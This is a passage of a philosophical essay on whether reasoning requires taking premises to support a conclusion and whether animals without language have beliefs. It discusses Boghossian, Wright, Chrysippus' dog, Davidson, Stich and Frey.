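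Melis proposes an *unreflective* taking, which involves no attitude to any claim about whether the premises support the conclusion. Seen from outside, it consists of dispositions. A genuine reasoner would not base a conclusion on premises that gave it no reasonable support, and she would drop the conclusion if she lost a premise and had no other reason to keep it. Suppose Sam hears that Barcelona won and concludes that Real Madrid, their opponents, lost. Her reason is good, but she lacks the first disposition, because she dislikes Real Madrid so much that she would have concluded the same from almost any news.

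Melis suggests that a reasoner feels that a step is right or doubtful. He draws on experiments in which people and other animals had to judge whether a pattern was dense or sparse. A mistake led to a time-out, but they could skip a trial, and they did so mainly in borderline cases. A feeling of uncertainty would explain why they skipped, even if they weren't thinking about their own judgement. A similar feeling could lead a reasoner to draw a conclusion or hold back.

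Melis's account seems to depend more on the dispositions than on the feelings of rightness. Valerie Thompson and colleagues found that these feelings followed the plausibility of a conclusion more closely than the validity of the step. Melis accepts that the feelings are fallible and says that they give only initial guidance. But an association can presumably feel right too, as when "pepper" follows "salt" without hesitation, so the feeling can't be what makes a step an inference. If the account rests on the dispositions instead, it is not obvious that anything in it deserves the name "taking". McHugh and Way distinguish taking premises to support a conclusion from merely *treating* them as if they did, and Sam's better-behaved counterpart might only be treating them that way.

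### Reasoning without the taking condition

McHugh and Way would drop the condition altogether. Someone looking for her keys thinks they are in her bag or her jacket, finds they are not in her jacket, and concludes they are in her bag. It seems a young child could do the same without having the concept of support.

They also think that the arguments for the condition fail. Inferring from a horoscope that one thinks worthless is odd because it is irrational by one's own standards, whether or not inference requires a belief about support. It would be just as odd to believe that it will rain while thinking that there is no reason to believe it. Yet believing something can't always require a second belief that there is a reason for the first, or nobody could believe anything without believing infinitely many things. Boghossian's explanation of the Fermat's Last Theorem case doesn't solve the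 problem, since one can equally ask why nobody can see directly that the axioms support the theorem.

They keep a weaker claim, that anyone who infers is *committed* to the view that the premises support the conclusion. This means it would be irrational to continue the inference while denying or doubting that they do. A person can have this commitment without ever having thought about it.

Wright reaches the same conclusion from the regress argument. He argues that thought must at some point move from one state to another without anything certifying the move, or it would never start. He sees no good reason not to call such moves inferences. He proposes that someone infers a conclusion when she comes to accept it *for the reason that* she accepts the premises. He compares this with action. A woman who wants a beer and believes there is some in the fridge can walk to the kitchen for those reasons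 without thinking of them as reasons. Wright says a child or "a smart dog" can act for reasons in the same way.

Wright's example of inference is a boy playing hide-and-seek who sees his friend's bicycle against a tree. The boy believes that his friend would not hide where he left it, so he runs off to look elsewhere. According to Wright, the boy's beliefs about where the bicycle is and where his friend would not hide fully explain why he thinks his friend is somewhere else.

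Wright admits that this proposal is weak because he cannot say what it is to do something for a reason. Without that, he can say only that the boy's thoughts are his reasons and the gloomy man's are not, which is true but explains little. Wright also sees a difficulty in people who regularly reason badly, for example by inferring "the streets are dry" from "if it rained, the streets are wet" and "it did not rain".

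Still, the case against the condition is strong, because its defenders have not found a version that avoids the regress and also adds something to the dispositions. In *Inference Without the Taking Condition*, Smithies claims only that takings cannot explain all the knowledge people ordinarily think they gain by inference, not that they are incoherent. Adults sometimes reflect on whether their evidence supports a conclusion, and then they meet Boghossian's condition. But if other reasoning does not need to meet it, an animal's inability to think about evidence does not show that the animal cannot reason.

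### Inference and association

Without the condition, something else has to separate inference from one thought merely causing another. Siegel, in *Inference without Reckoning*, argues that people regularly draw inferences without representing what they are responding to, or why. To explain such cases, Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum propose that a mind infers when it follows a logical rule that is part of how it works. Unless something interferes, someone who thinks that Bertha is a brown cow will also think that Bertha is a cow. She does so because of the structure of the first thought, and would likewise go from thinking that Bertha is a grey horse to thinking that Bertha is a horse. The rule does not have to appear anywhere in her mind as a statement, so it is not an extra premise of the kind that Carroll's Tortoise demands.

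On this view, not every built-in rule is a rule of inference. An engineer could build a device that always goes from "it is raining" to "the streets are wet". Its rule would work only for rain and streets, whereas the woman who infers that the streets are wet follows a rule that works equally well for any subject.

Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum support this with a case in which association predicts the wrong result. A student who suffers humiliating initiation rites often likes his fraternity more than a student who joins without them does. If he merely associated the fraternity with the rites, he should like it less. They suggest that he believes he is not stupid, believes that it would be stupid to suffer the rites for a mediocre club, and concludes that the club is excellent. They cite a 1964 study in which people with lowered self-esteem did not change their attitudes in this way, as one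 would expect if they lacked the first of these beliefs.

However, people's reasoning often depends on its subject matter, which a purely logical rule would ignore. In the psychologist Peter Wason's card task, people see four cards and a statement such as "if a card has a vowel on one side, it has an even number on the other". They must turn over the cards that could prove the statement false, which are the vowel and the odd number. Most people choose wrongly, but most choose correctly when the statement is about sealed letters needing a 50-lire stamp, although the logic is the same. Melis concludes that most everyday reasoning does not depend on logical form alone. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum can attribute the errors to interference with a logical rule that people still have, but the more interference they allow, the harder it is to show that the rule exists.

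Psychologists who study animals draw the line differently, mostly following a 1995 paper by David Premack. As Melis explains it, association links two events the animal has perceived, whereas inference links a perceived event to one it only imagines. Inference may also involve a search for causes. An animal that succeeds on the first trial is probably inferring, while slow improvement over many trials suggests association. Performing equally well whether or not the cue has a causal connection with the reward also suggests association.

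Allen's *Transitive inference in animals* discusses a task that shows how hard it is to tell reasoning from other processes. Researchers label five arbitrary stimuli A to E and train an animal on neighbouring pairs, always rewarding it for choosing A over B, B over C, C over D, and D over E. Then they offer it B and D together for the first time. B and D were each the rewarded choice in one of their two training pairs, yet rats, pigeons and monkeys reliably choose B. It looks as if they have put the stimuli in order and inferred that B ranks above D.

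But B had often appeared beside A, which was always rewarded, and B may have gained some value from A. To test this, researchers trained pigeons on only two pairs. Choosing A over B always brought food, choosing C over D brought food half the time, and choosing B or D never did. This training gave the pigeons no basis for inferring that B ranked above D, yet they still tended to prefer B. A simple artificial neural network that learns by correcting its errors also comes to choose B over D in the five-item task.

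This does not show that animals never make the inference. Allen objects to the habit of preferring an associative explanation whenever one is available. Pigeons may take months to learn four pairs of arbitrary shapes, whereas monkeys quickly learn who dominates whom in a large troop. A troop of 80 baboons contains 3,160 pairs. Chickens that see a stranger defeat a bird they know to be dominant, even once, never start a fight with the stranger. The same choice can come from inference or association, and researchers can tell which only by changing the task until the two would lead to different choices.

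### Whether all computation is reasoning

The neural network in Allen's example computes its preference for B, whether or not it has inferred anything. This gives some reason to doubt that all computation is reasoning, and three other cases make the difference clearer.

A calculator has no reasons in Wright's sense, because it accepts nothing. It comes closer to meeting Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's definition, since it manipulates structured symbols according to built-in rules, though its rules are arithmetical. A theorem-proving program comes closer still, because it produces "Q" from "P or Q" and "not P", whatever P and Q stand for. But Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum define inference as a transition between *thoughts*, and they assume that the states involved are mental. Whether the program reasons therefore depends on whether its strings of symbols are thoughts, which we can't determine from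 its rules alone.

Early vision, the first stages of seeing, fails to qualify as reasoning on different grounds. Kornblith counts as inference any interaction between representations that depends on their content, which would seem to include early vision. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum object that early vision follows rules about light and surfaces, whereas inference follows logical rules that apply to any subject. A person's beliefs also have little effect on early vision, so a straight stick in water looks bent even to someone who knows it is straight. McHugh and Way exclude it too, because they take inference to be something a person does, not something that happens inside her visual system.

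The third case is a student proving that the sum of two odd numbers is even. She writes the numbers as 2m + 1 and 2n + 1, adds them to get 2m + 2n + 2, and rewrites this as 2(m + n + 1), which is even. A computer, or a student who had learned the steps by rote, could make the same changes to the symbols. On most of the accounts above, her proof counts as reasoning since she accepts the last line because she accepts the earlier ones. A classmate who accepts the theorem because the lecturer says it follows from the definitions also takes the premises to support it, but Wright asks whether this classmate has made the inference.

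The student's "because" seems to involve more than a readiness to correct whatever depends on a mistake. If she noticed that she had added wrongly, she would withdraw the lines that depend on the sum. A calculator does nothing similar when its user notices a typing error. A spreadsheet does, since it recalculates every total that depends on a figure when someone changes that figure, but few people would say that it reasons about a company's profits. Its states depend on one another in the right way, but it seems to have no view about the profits, because nothing in it takes the figures to be true.

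Computation does not seem to be enough for reasoning, unless one is willing to say that spreadsheets and retinas reason. A spreadsheet might fall short because it has no states in which something is taken or supposed to be so. That would tie reasoning to belief, at least if a system can have such states only by taking something to be so.

### Reasoning from what one does not believe

It is not the only way, as the chess player shows, and people can even reason from premises they think are false. To prove that there is no largest whole number, a mathematician supposes that there is one, N, though she doesn't believe it. Then N + 1 is also a whole number and is larger than N, which contradicts the supposition, so there is no largest whole number.

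Boghossian set such cases aside by defining inference as reasoning with beliefs. Wright widens the definition by replacing belief with acceptance, which includes accepting something only within a supposition. The mathematician accepts only within her supposition that N + 1 is larger than the largest number. When the proof is over, she has given up the supposition but believes the conclusion outright. According to Wright, she infers the conclusion from her judgement that the supposition leads to a contradiction. Similarly, a passenger may suppose that her train is late, work out that she would miss her connection, and conclude that *if* it is late she will miss it. She need not believe that the train is late or that she will miss her connection.

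Like the chess player, both of these reasoners still believe many things, which might suggest that reasoning always requires having beliefs.

The examples don't prove this, because they all involve people, who have beliefs anyway. A theorem prover could treat its axioms as suppositions and report only what follows from them, and a language model's written working might be similar. If such systems suppose things, they might reason without belief. One objection is that supposing makes sense only by contrast with believing. To suppose that N exists is to keep that thought separate from what one believes, which a system without beliefs can't do. This objection seems plausible but isn't a proof, and anyone who defines supposing by its effects on other states could reject it.

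Wright's view also bears on whether something can believe without reasoning. He compares basic rules of inference with the principle that people do what they think will get them what they want. People can act without accepting this principle, but if someone never acted in line with it, though free to do so, we would have no basis for attributing any particular beliefs or desires to her. Similarly, Wright suggests, a creature whose thoughts never conformed to the basic rules would not have those thoughts at all. If that is correct, every believer must be able to make at least a few simple, unreflective inferences.

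### Chrysippus' dog

The oldest example of an animal that seems to reason comes from the Stoic philosopher Chrysippus, in the third century BC. His account is lost, but Sextus Empiricus, who wanted to refute him, repeated it. A dog chasing its quarry comes to a place where three paths meet. It sniffs at two of them, finds no scent, and runs down the third without sniffing. Chrysippus held that the dog "in effect reasons" that its quarry went down the first, second or third path, that it did not go down the first or second, and that it therefore went down the third. This is a disjunctive syllogism ("A or B; not A; therefore B") with one extra alternative.

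Aberdein's *Logic for Dogs* traces the story through two thousand years of argument. Scholars at Cambridge debated it before King James in 1615. Matthew Wren objected that the dog had simply smelled which way its quarry went, and the poet Coleridge later suggested that a breeze had carried the scent. Real dogs may well follow a scent in this way, but that leaves open what an animal would be doing if it chose the third path without smelling anything there.

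Philo of Alexandria had a better reply. He thought that an observer can describe the dog's behaviour as a syllogism, but that the dog acts from a natural capacity and does not use one. Aberdein points out that the same applies to people, who seldom think of syllogisms when they search for something. If Philo's reply shows that the dog does not reason, it also shows that a person looking for her keys does not. The reply works only if reasoning requires being aware that one is reasoning, which is close to the taking condition.

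Rescorla (2009), in *Chrysippus' dog as a case study in non-linguistic cognition*, gives a different explanation, in which the dog reasons about probabilities using a mental map. The dog treats each path as a place where its quarry might be and adjusts the probabilities as it sniffs. For example, suppose that all three paths start out equally likely, and that the dog's nose misses a real scent one time in ten but never detects a scent that isn't there. The probabilities then change like this:

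| | First path | Second path | Third path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before sniffing | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| No scent on the first path | 4.8% | 47.6% | 47.6% |
| No scent on the second path either | 8.3% | 8.3% | 83.3% |

If the quarry took the third path, the dog would certainly smell nothing on the other two. If it took the first or second, the dog would smell nothing only if its nose failed, which has a one in ten chance. The three possibilities therefore have weights of 0.1, 0.1 and 1, and the probability that the quarry took the third path is 1/1.2, or about 83 per cent. That is probably high enough to make running down it worthwhile, and the dog needs no thoughts containing "or" or "not".

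In a syllogism, by contrast, the conclusion must be true if the premises are. Melis warns against using how sure the dog seems to tell the two apart. A mathematician may doubt the result of a long, valid proof, and almost everyone is certain that the sun will rise tomorrow, although no deduction guarantees it. A dog that used the syllogism might also be only 83 per cent sure, because it did not fully trust its nose.

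A better test would change what the dog knows beforehand. Suppose eight hares in ten take the first path and one in ten takes each of the others. After two failed sniffs, the chance that the hare took the third path is only about 53 per cent, and the chance that it took the first is still 42 per cent. A dog that updates a map would have good reason to go back and sniff again. A dog that relied on the syllogism alone would run down the third path, since "it did not go this way" excludes the first path however often hares take it. Even this test would not be decisive, because a dog could use the syllogism and also consider how far to trust each premise. Modern versions of the story, such as the cups task, face the same problem.

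Rescorla's explanation counts against deduction in the dog, but he still presents map-updating as reasoning. He notes that anyone who believes animals think in a fundamentally different way from people has to describe processes that differ from human thought in a principled way. Updating a map is a good candidate. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum could not call map-updating inference if the map lacks the sentence-like structure they require, though they accept inferences about probability between thoughts that have this structure. The format doesn't matter to Melis, only that the dog forms a new representation on the basis of earlier ones and in response to evidence. Newen and Sreckovic (2024), in *Rethinking Inference*, would place the dog on several scales, including how far its method carries over to other situations and what form its representations take.

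On all but the most demanding of these views, a dog that did what Chrysippus described would be a poor example of belief without reasoning, because it would have worked out where its quarry went. Rescorla took his explanation from robotics, where engineers use such calculations to let a robot estimate its position. If the calculation alone made the dog a reasoner, the robot would be one too. Someone who thinks the dog reasons but the robot doesn't has to find another difference between them, perhaps that the dog takes its quarry to be in a particular place, while the robot doesn't take anything to be true.

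## The argument that animals without language have no beliefs

The American philosopher Norman Malcolm was sure that a dog can believe its quarry is in a particular place. In "Thoughtless Brutes", from the early 1970s, he described a dog chasing a neighbour's cat. The cat runs towards an oak, but swerves at the last moment and disappears up a nearby maple. The dog doesn't see the swerve, so it rears up against the oak and barks into the branches. Malcolm thought that anyone watching would say, "He thinks that the cat went up that oak." Donald Davidson later repeated the story to dispute Malcolm's conclusion, and his version appears in Notes from the Wired's *Rational Animals by Donald Davidson* (2025).

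It matters that the dog is at the wrong tree. If it had stopped under the maple, one could say it was just reacting to the cat. There is no cat in the oak to react to, so it is natural to explain the barking by what the dog takes to be true.

Malcolm was answering Descartes, who held that speech is the only certain sign of thought. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Animal Minds*, Descartes seems to have meant thoughts that come to mind at a particular moment. Malcolm accepted that a dog may never *have the thought that* the cat is in the tree, but insisted that it can still *think that* the cat is there. A woman who steps round a puddle while talking on the phone thinks there is a puddle in front of her, even if the thought never crosses her mind. This is a good answer to Descartes, but it doesn't help against someone who doubts that the dog has any beliefs at all.

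Davidson's "Thought and Talk" (1975) and "Rational Animals" (1982) contain the best-known arguments that only creatures with language have beliefs. Before writing the second paper, he had lectured at least ten times under the title "Why Animals Can't Think". He regarded the animals as only a picturesque way into the question of what thought is.

### Beliefs about trees

Suppose the oak is also the oldest tree in sight. Does the dog think that the cat went up the oldest tree in sight? A person can believe that Benjamin Franklin invented bifocals without believing that the first postmaster general of the United States did, although they were the same man. We can ask a person which of these she believes, but we can't ask the dog, and Davidson concluded that its behaviour could never justify such fine distinctions. He thought this undermined our confidence in exact reports of what dogs believe,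 but he did not claim it proves that they believe nothing.

A dog's behaviour can justify some of these distinctions, though. In his 1998 conference paper *Animal Belief*, Fellows describes coming home at night to a dark house. His dog rushes at him growling, then starts to whimper when he turns on the light. The dog treats the same man differently as an intruder and as its master, and it is natural to say that at first it did not realise who he was. The question about the oldest tree may have an answer too. If nothing the dog ever does depends on a tree's age, there is no reason to think it has any belief about which tree is oldest.

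The philosopher David Armstrong gave a more general reply in 1973. He argued that when we say the dog believes the cat is up the oak, we say which animal and which tree the dog's belief is about, but not how the dog thinks of them. We describe people's beliefs this way too. Suppose a boy comes home crying from his first day at school, and his mother tells his father that the boy thinks Ms Sanchez is too strict. This explains the tears even if the boy has not yet learned his teacher's name.

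Davidson's argument from holism, the view that a belief has its content only within a network of other beliefs, threatens even this modest kind of report. It goes roughly as follows:

1. What a belief is about depends on its place in a pattern of other beliefs, most of them true.
2. So a creature can have a belief about a tree only if it has many general beliefs about trees, for example that they grow, need soil and water, and can burn.
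3. Only speech could give us adequate grounds for crediting a creature with general beliefs like these.
4. So we have no adequate grounds for saying that a dog has a belief about a tree.

Davidson thought that when someone knows too little about a thing, it becomes unclear what they are thinking about, though he did not require any particular list of beliefs. His example was the claim that some ancient people believed the earth was flat. The earth is one of several large, cool bodies circling a hot star, and Davidson questioned whether people who believed none of this were thinking about the earth.

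In *Rationality* (1964), Jonathan Bennett argued that an animal without language cannot express general beliefs separately from beliefs about the past. A dog that avoids wasps, for example, might believe that wasps sting or that one stung it last week. A person could say which, but the dog would behave the same way in either case. Bennett concluded that animals have neither kind of belief, on the principle that two states are separate only if they can show up separately in behaviour.

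Davidson's argument concerns only our grounds for calling the dog a believer. Starzak and Newen, in *How to ascribe beliefs to animals*, read him as claiming more: that dogs lack the network of general beliefs and therefore have no beliefs. That conclusion needs the stronger premise that dogs have too few general beliefs, not just that we can't detect them.

The argument also depends on how large the network of beliefs has to be. Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore objected that no two people share all their background beliefs about anything, so a strict holism would mean that no two people ever have beliefs about the same thing. George Graham gave the example of a musicologist and a layman who both believe that Horowitz was a better classical pianist than Rubinstein, although the musicologist knows far more about piano playing. Fellows answers that the two must share many beliefs to recognise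 that they agree. But people can agree without ever knowing it, and a dog and its owner may agree in this way too.

A weaker premise than Davidson's is plausible. If an animal barked at an oak but had no expectations about it, it would be odd to say that the animal believed anything about the oak. Malcolm's dog presumably has quite a few expectations. It stops at the trunk, so it seems to expect the tree to be solid, and it looks up, so it seems to expect that a cat can climb. It knows nothing about soil or leaves, but it isn't clear why it should have to. Hans-Johann Glock thinks that considerations like Davidson's limit animals to simple thoughts but don't rule out thought altogether. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Animal Cognition* lists him among those who hold that a creature can have concepts without language. Starzak and Newen say that holism draws no sharp line between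 a network that is rich enough and one that is too poor, so it fits well with the idea that an animal's states can be more or less like beliefs.

Holism also bears on whether anything can believe without reasoning. For Davidson, beliefs get their content from their logical connections with other beliefs, so it is hard to see how a creature could have beliefs but be unable to draw even the simplest conclusion from them. He also held that no creature can reason without beliefs. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Bennett allowed in *Linguistic Behaviour* (1976) that a dog might believe both that a cat is in the tree and that an animal is in the tree, but denied that it could have inferred one from the other, which would be belief without reasoning. He argued that if animals drew such inferences at all, they would draw them from every belief they have, which is absurd. This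 argument seems weak, because people draw only a few of the conclusions open to them, and a dog might likewise draw only those it has some use for.

### Whether anyone can say what the dog believes

The philosopher Stich (1979), in *Do Animals Have Beliefs?*, starts from a dilemma. A man sees his wife put beer in the refrigerator. Some hours later, salty crisps make him want a beer, and he goes to the refrigerator. The only plausible explanation for this mentions what he believes and wants, and a dog that returns to a bone seems to call for the same kind of explanation. Dogs and people are so closely related that it would be surprising if beliefs explained what people do but not what dogs do.

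On the other hand, it is hard to say what the dog believes. In Stich's example, a dog named Fido watches his master bury a bone in the yard and then digs at the spot. But Fido has no idea where bones come from or what they do in a body. He would ignore the tiny bones of a middle ear or the collarbone of a blue whale, and he might mistake realistic plastic covered in flavoured soy protein for a bone. Stich argues that we would not credit a person this ignorant with beliefs about bones.

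Armstrong thought psychologists could discover the exact content of a dog's beliefs, though it might take them generations. Stich asks us to suppose that they have finished and have a complete list of the shapes, textures and chemical properties that make Fido treat a thing as a bone. A bone with all these properties is now in front of Fido, and he tenses with anticipation. Stich argues that it is still wrong to say Fido believes there is a bone there, for the same reasons as before. It is even worse, on his view, to say Fido believes there is an object with such and such organic molecules on its surface, since Fido knows no chemistry. Stich's explanation is that we can put someone's belief into words only if much of their network of beliefs resembles our own. Davidson's requirement was instead that the surrounding beliefs be mostly true.

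Stich thought that our everyday concept of belief does not settle whether dogs have beliefs, and he ended by paraphrasing his young son: "A little bit they do. And a little bit they don't." The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy nevertheless lays out his argument as if he had concluded that they have none. He thought that a dog may well have states that, like beliefs, arise from perception and combine with desires to produce action, but whose content we cannot state. Both calling these states beliefs and refusing to do so cause problems. If we call them beliefs but nobody can say what they are beliefs *that*, they seem to be neither true nor false. It then makes no sense to ask whether the dog reasons well, since good reasoning usually leads from truths to truths. If we refuse to call them beliefs, whether a creature has beliefs depends on how much it resembles us, and a future scientist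 explaining a theory wholly unlike ours to her students would be expressing no beliefs at all.

Colin Allen, Marc Bekoff and José Bermúdez have suggested an easier way to put the dog's belief into words. Researchers would study what an animal can tell apart and then give words special meanings to fit. They could use "chewbone" to mean anything with the properties Fido can distinguish, and report that Fido believes there is a chewbone in front of him. His belief would then be true or false depending on whether one is there.

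If the list includes everything that excites Fido, he could never mistake something else for a chewbone, and a state that can't be mistaken is not a belief. But what an animal does next can suggest that it made a mistake. In another of Fellows's examples, a dog rushes up to a bone-shaped piece of plastic on a lawn, bites it, drops it and leaves. The dog seems to have found that the plastic was not what it expected, which is a reason to leave the plastic off the list. Allen has made this into a test for having a concept. The animal must distinguish some things of the relevant kind from others, and be able to detect some of its own errors in doing so and learn from them to do it better. Fellows himself concludes that the dog can't have believed the plastic was a bone, because it has no beliefs about plastic or calcium. But a dog can discover that something is no good to chew without having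 beliefs about what it is made of.

Starzak and Newen argue that Stich asks for more precision than we expect when we talk about people. A three-year-old believes that Uncle Bob is coming tomorrow and starts painting a picture for him. She could not define "uncle", but saying that she believes this explains why she is painting, and listeners automatically allow for her age. Likewise, "Fido believes there is a bone there" explains why he digs in one corner of the yard and not another, as long as we don't take it to imply that he knows anatomy. Starzak and Newen accept that how closely the wording must match what the believer thinks depends on what we want to explain.

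They also argue that we can have reason to think an animal has beliefs without knowing what it believes. Someone who believes that the sun is shining may go to the beach to get a tan or stay at home to avoid skin cancer, depending on what else she believes and wants. By contrast, some ants carry dead nestmates out of the nest because the smell of oleic acid triggers this one response, and we need not suppose that they have beliefs about death. An animal that can use the same information for many purposes, including new ones, is more like the person than the ant. On their account, the piping plover, which Kornblith thinks can reason, falls somewhere in between, because it uses what it learns about predators only to decide when to feign injury.

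The philosopher Jacob Beck offers another reason why a dog's beliefs might be hard to put into words. He suggests that animals think in a format more like a picture than a sentence. Nobody can translate the *Mona Lisa* into English, but the painting still depicts something. People also have states like this, such as the rough sense that one flock of birds is larger than another, which no sentence about numbers captures exactly.

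If Beck is right, Stich's argument could be sound but show only that our sentences don't fit what the dog believes. Showing that the belief itself lacks exact content would take a further argument that nothing in the dog's behaviour or brain settles whether it believes that a cat is in the tree or only that some small furry thing is. That may well be true in many cases. But a vague belief is still a belief, and a belief that someone is coming can be true or false even if it leaves much open about who it is.

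Stich's case against animal beliefs and Fellows's argument both move from the premise that a dog lacks the concept of a bone to the conclusion that it has no beliefs about bones. But Byrne (2021), in *Concepts, Belief, and Perception*, defines having the concept of a dog as having at least one belief about dogs as such. If the concept of a bone works the same way, nobody can establish that a dog lacks it without first establishing that the dog has no beliefs about bones. Byrne thinks that lizards and bees have both concepts and beliefs. His definition is partly a stipulation, so it can't prove that they do, but anyone who accepts it can't use the lack of a concept as an independent reason to deny that an animal has the belief.

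### Surprise and the concept of belief

The main argument of "Rational Animals" does not depend on what the dog believes about anything in particular. Davidson imagined someone who believes that there is a coin in his pocket, feels for it and finds none. He is surprised. If he had had no belief about the coin, an empty pocket would not have surprised him. Davidson built the following argument on this difference:

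1. Whoever has beliefs can be surprised when something turns out not to be as they believed.
2. To be surprised is to realise that something one believed was false.
3. To realise this, one must have the concept of belief, and so the idea that things may differ from how one takes them to be.
4. Only creatures that communicate in language can have this idea.
5. So only creatures that communicate in language have beliefs.

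This would prove much more than Stich's argument. Dogs would have no beliefs at all, however vague, and neither would babies.

"Thought and Talk" gives a shorter version of the argument that leaves out surprise. In it, Davidson says that nobody can have a belief "unless he understands the possibility of being mistaken". Murphy's lecture notes *Donald Davidson* illustrate this with the hammer orchid, a flower whose lip looks so much like a female wasp that male wasps try to mate with it. Murphy says the wasp has no mistaken belief and "just does what it does", whereas a man deceived by a plant that looked like a woman would have believed something false. The contrast is convincing, but the man's belief would be false even if it never occurred to him that he might be wrong. Fellows, who wants to defend Davidson's conclusion, also thinks this step can be resisted. He asks why an animal would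 need to monitor its beliefs when changes in the world can correct them without any reflection.

The American philosopher Fred Dretske described a bird that eats a monarch butterfly, vomits because monarchs feed on toxic milkweed, and afterwards avoids monarchs. It also avoids viceroys, which look almost the same but are not poisonous. Dretske held that what the bird represents explains its behaviour in both cases, and that this is enough to give it a reason for what it does. If he is right, the bird is mistaken about the viceroy without having any idea of what a mistake is. But the bird learned to avoid monarchs by association, so a sceptic could reply that it does not have a belief.

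Tyler Burge makes a related point about perception in *Origins of Objectivity* (2010). When a friend walks away down a street, the image of her on the retina shrinks, but she does not look as if she is shrinking, because the visual system separates her size from the changing image. Many animals' visual systems do the same, so the animals represent things as having sizes of their own, although they have presumably never thought about the distinction between appearance and reality. Burge thinks a creature's mind has to make this distinction, but that Davidson was wrong to require the creature to think about it.

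### The empty bowl

Suppose a dog hears its owner rattle the food bag at the usual time, trots into the kitchen and finds its bowl empty. It stops, sniffs the rim and looks up at its owner. Most owners would say the dog was surprised.

The philosopher Peter Carruthers's account of surprise fits this dog without giving it the concept of belief. A mechanism in the dog's head receives two contents, that there is food in the bowl and that there is no food in the bowl. Because they conflict, the mechanism makes the dog more alert, widens its eyes and turns its attention to the bowl. On Carruthers's account, being surprised is being aware of these changes. The mechanism compares what the dog expected with what it found, and the dog doesn't have to think *that it expected* anything. Michael Tye and John Searle also hold that a creature can revise its beliefs without being aware of doing so.

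To recognise that it was wrong, the dog would need the further thought that it had believed there was food in the bowl and that this belief was false. Nothing it does in the kitchen requires this thought, and a more elaborate test might not reveal it either. On some evenings the owner could fill the bowl and let another dog empty it, leaving crumbs and a smell. On others she could rattle the bag but put nothing in the bowl. The dog would be right until the food was eaten in the first case, but wrong from the start in the second. If it looked for the other dog after the first and stopped trusting the rattle after the second, thoughts about the food, the other dog and the bag would be enough to explain its behaviour.

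So the startled dog probably only detects a mismatch. This does not support Davidson's argument, whichever way "surprise" is defined. If detecting a mismatch is enough for surprise, then surprise does not require realising that one's belief was false. If surprise does require this, the dog may never be surprised, but then it is no longer obvious that every believer must be capable of surprise. The coin example makes it plausible that people who have beliefs react when the world doesn't match them, but it gives no reason to think that every creature with beliefs must also understand its reaction as the discovery of a false belief.

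The mismatch is not strong evidence that the dog has beliefs, either. A thermostat detects a difference between the set temperature and the temperature of the room, and few people think that it believes anything. Carruthers explains how a creature that *already* has beliefs could be surprised without having the concept of belief, but this does not show that the dog has beliefs. What the dog does next is better evidence. If it goes to look in the cupboard, or next time waits to hear food drop into the bowl before getting up, its expectation responds to evidence in roughly the way Flores requires of a belief.

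### Whether the concept of belief needs language

If the argument so far is right, Davidson cannot infer that a creature with beliefs must have the concept of belief. So even if that concept requires language, it doesn't follow that a dog has no beliefs. Davidson thought the concept does require language because, in his view, we learn the difference between how things are and how they seem to us by comparing our reactions with other people's. He called this triangulation, because two creatures react to the same object and to each other.

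Murphy illustrates it with two monkeys that scream when they see a lion. One evening, in poor light, one of them reacts to a lion as if it were a gazelle. The other sees a gazelle reaction where there should have been a lion reaction, and so has an example of a mistake. A monkey living alone might make the same error and suffer for it, but would have no one else's reaction to compare with its own. This is a plausible account of where the idea of error could come from, but it does not show that language is necessary, because the monkeys have only screams. Davidson admitted that he had no direct argument that only language could provide the comparison.

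Fellows found a logical gap in Davidson's other supporting argument. Someone trying to understand an unknown language has to assume that its speakers have certain beliefs to work out what their words mean. This may show that anyone who uses a language has the concept of belief. But Davidson needed the converse, that anyone who has the concept of belief uses a language, and that doesn't follow.

Robert Lurz objects that people attribute beliefs to animals all the time just from watching them. If Davidson's argument from holism is sound, people have no justification for doing this, but they do it anyway. An animal might likewise attribute beliefs to another animal, with or without justification, and triangulation requires no more than that. Some researchers have suggested that chimpanzees and dolphins do attribute beliefs to others, though this is highly controversial.

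Fellows tried to repair Davidson's argument. According to his later journal article, *Animal Belief* (2000), a believer must be able to tell true beliefs from false ones, and a change in its beliefs from a change in the world. The conference paper explains that language might help because sentences have fairly stable meanings, so people who have put their beliefs into words can compare them with the world and with what others believe.

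His other argument concerns concepts. If everything red were round and everything round were red, "red" and "round" would apply to the same things but would still be different concepts, because there *could* be a red square. Having the concept of a bone therefore involves knowing what would count as a bone, as well as which things are bones. Fellows takes this to require counterfactual thought, which he explains by a procedure he credits to the philosopher Frank Ramsey. To decide whether B would be true if A were, one adds A to one's beliefs, changes the others as little as possible to keep them all consistent, and sees whether B follows. Since consistent beliefs are ones that could all be true together, Fellows concludes that anyone who has any concept must have the concept of truth, and with it the concept of belief.

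This argument doesn't prove that dogs lack beliefs, because its last step confuses keeping one's beliefs consistent with having the concept of consistency. On Wright's view of inference, a person can draw a conclusion for a reason without thinking of that reason as a reason. In the same way, a creature might give up one belief when it conflicts with another without thinking about conflict or truth. Knowing what *would* count as a bone may also involve much less than Fellows supposes. If a bird had only ever seen round red berries, its response to the first square red one could show whether it was looking for red things or round ones. And if having any concept required the concept of truth, a toddler who asks for her ball would need the concept of truth too.

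### What follows for ethics

In *Interests and Rights: The Case Against Animals* (1980), the philosopher R. G. Frey drew a moral conclusion from the claim that animals have no beliefs. Peter Singer had argued that we must take animals' interests into account, and Frey replied that animals have none. He argued that interests depend on desires, and desires depend on beliefs. A book collector, for example, wants to own a Gutenberg Bible because he believes that his collection lacks one. In Frey's view, to believe something is to hold that a declarative sentence is true. A cat has no language, so he concluded that it can't believe that the door is locked, and that it has no desires or interests. He said that human infants do not believe such things either. Like Davidson, he held that a believer must have the concept of belief.

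Believing something probably does not mean holding a *sentence* to be true, since people who have no language in common can still share a belief.

Tom Regan replied in *The Case for Animal Rights* (1983) that if Frey were right, no child could learn to speak. An adult holds up a ball and says "ball". To learn from this, the child must take the word to have something to do with the object before she knows any words. Frey could answer that children start with mere associations and acquire beliefs gradually as they learn to talk. But a child at that stage already reaches for some things and avoids others, guided by states that do much of what beliefs do, and it is hard to see why what she wants should not count as an interest.

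Regan later wrote that Frey denied animals "all but the faintest trace of mind", leaving them little more than pleasant and painful sensations. Even those sensations might be enough for a dog to have interests. A dog with its paw in a trap is in pain whether or not it believes its paw is trapped. Its wish for the pain to stop does not seem to depend on a belief the way the collector's wish for a Bible does.

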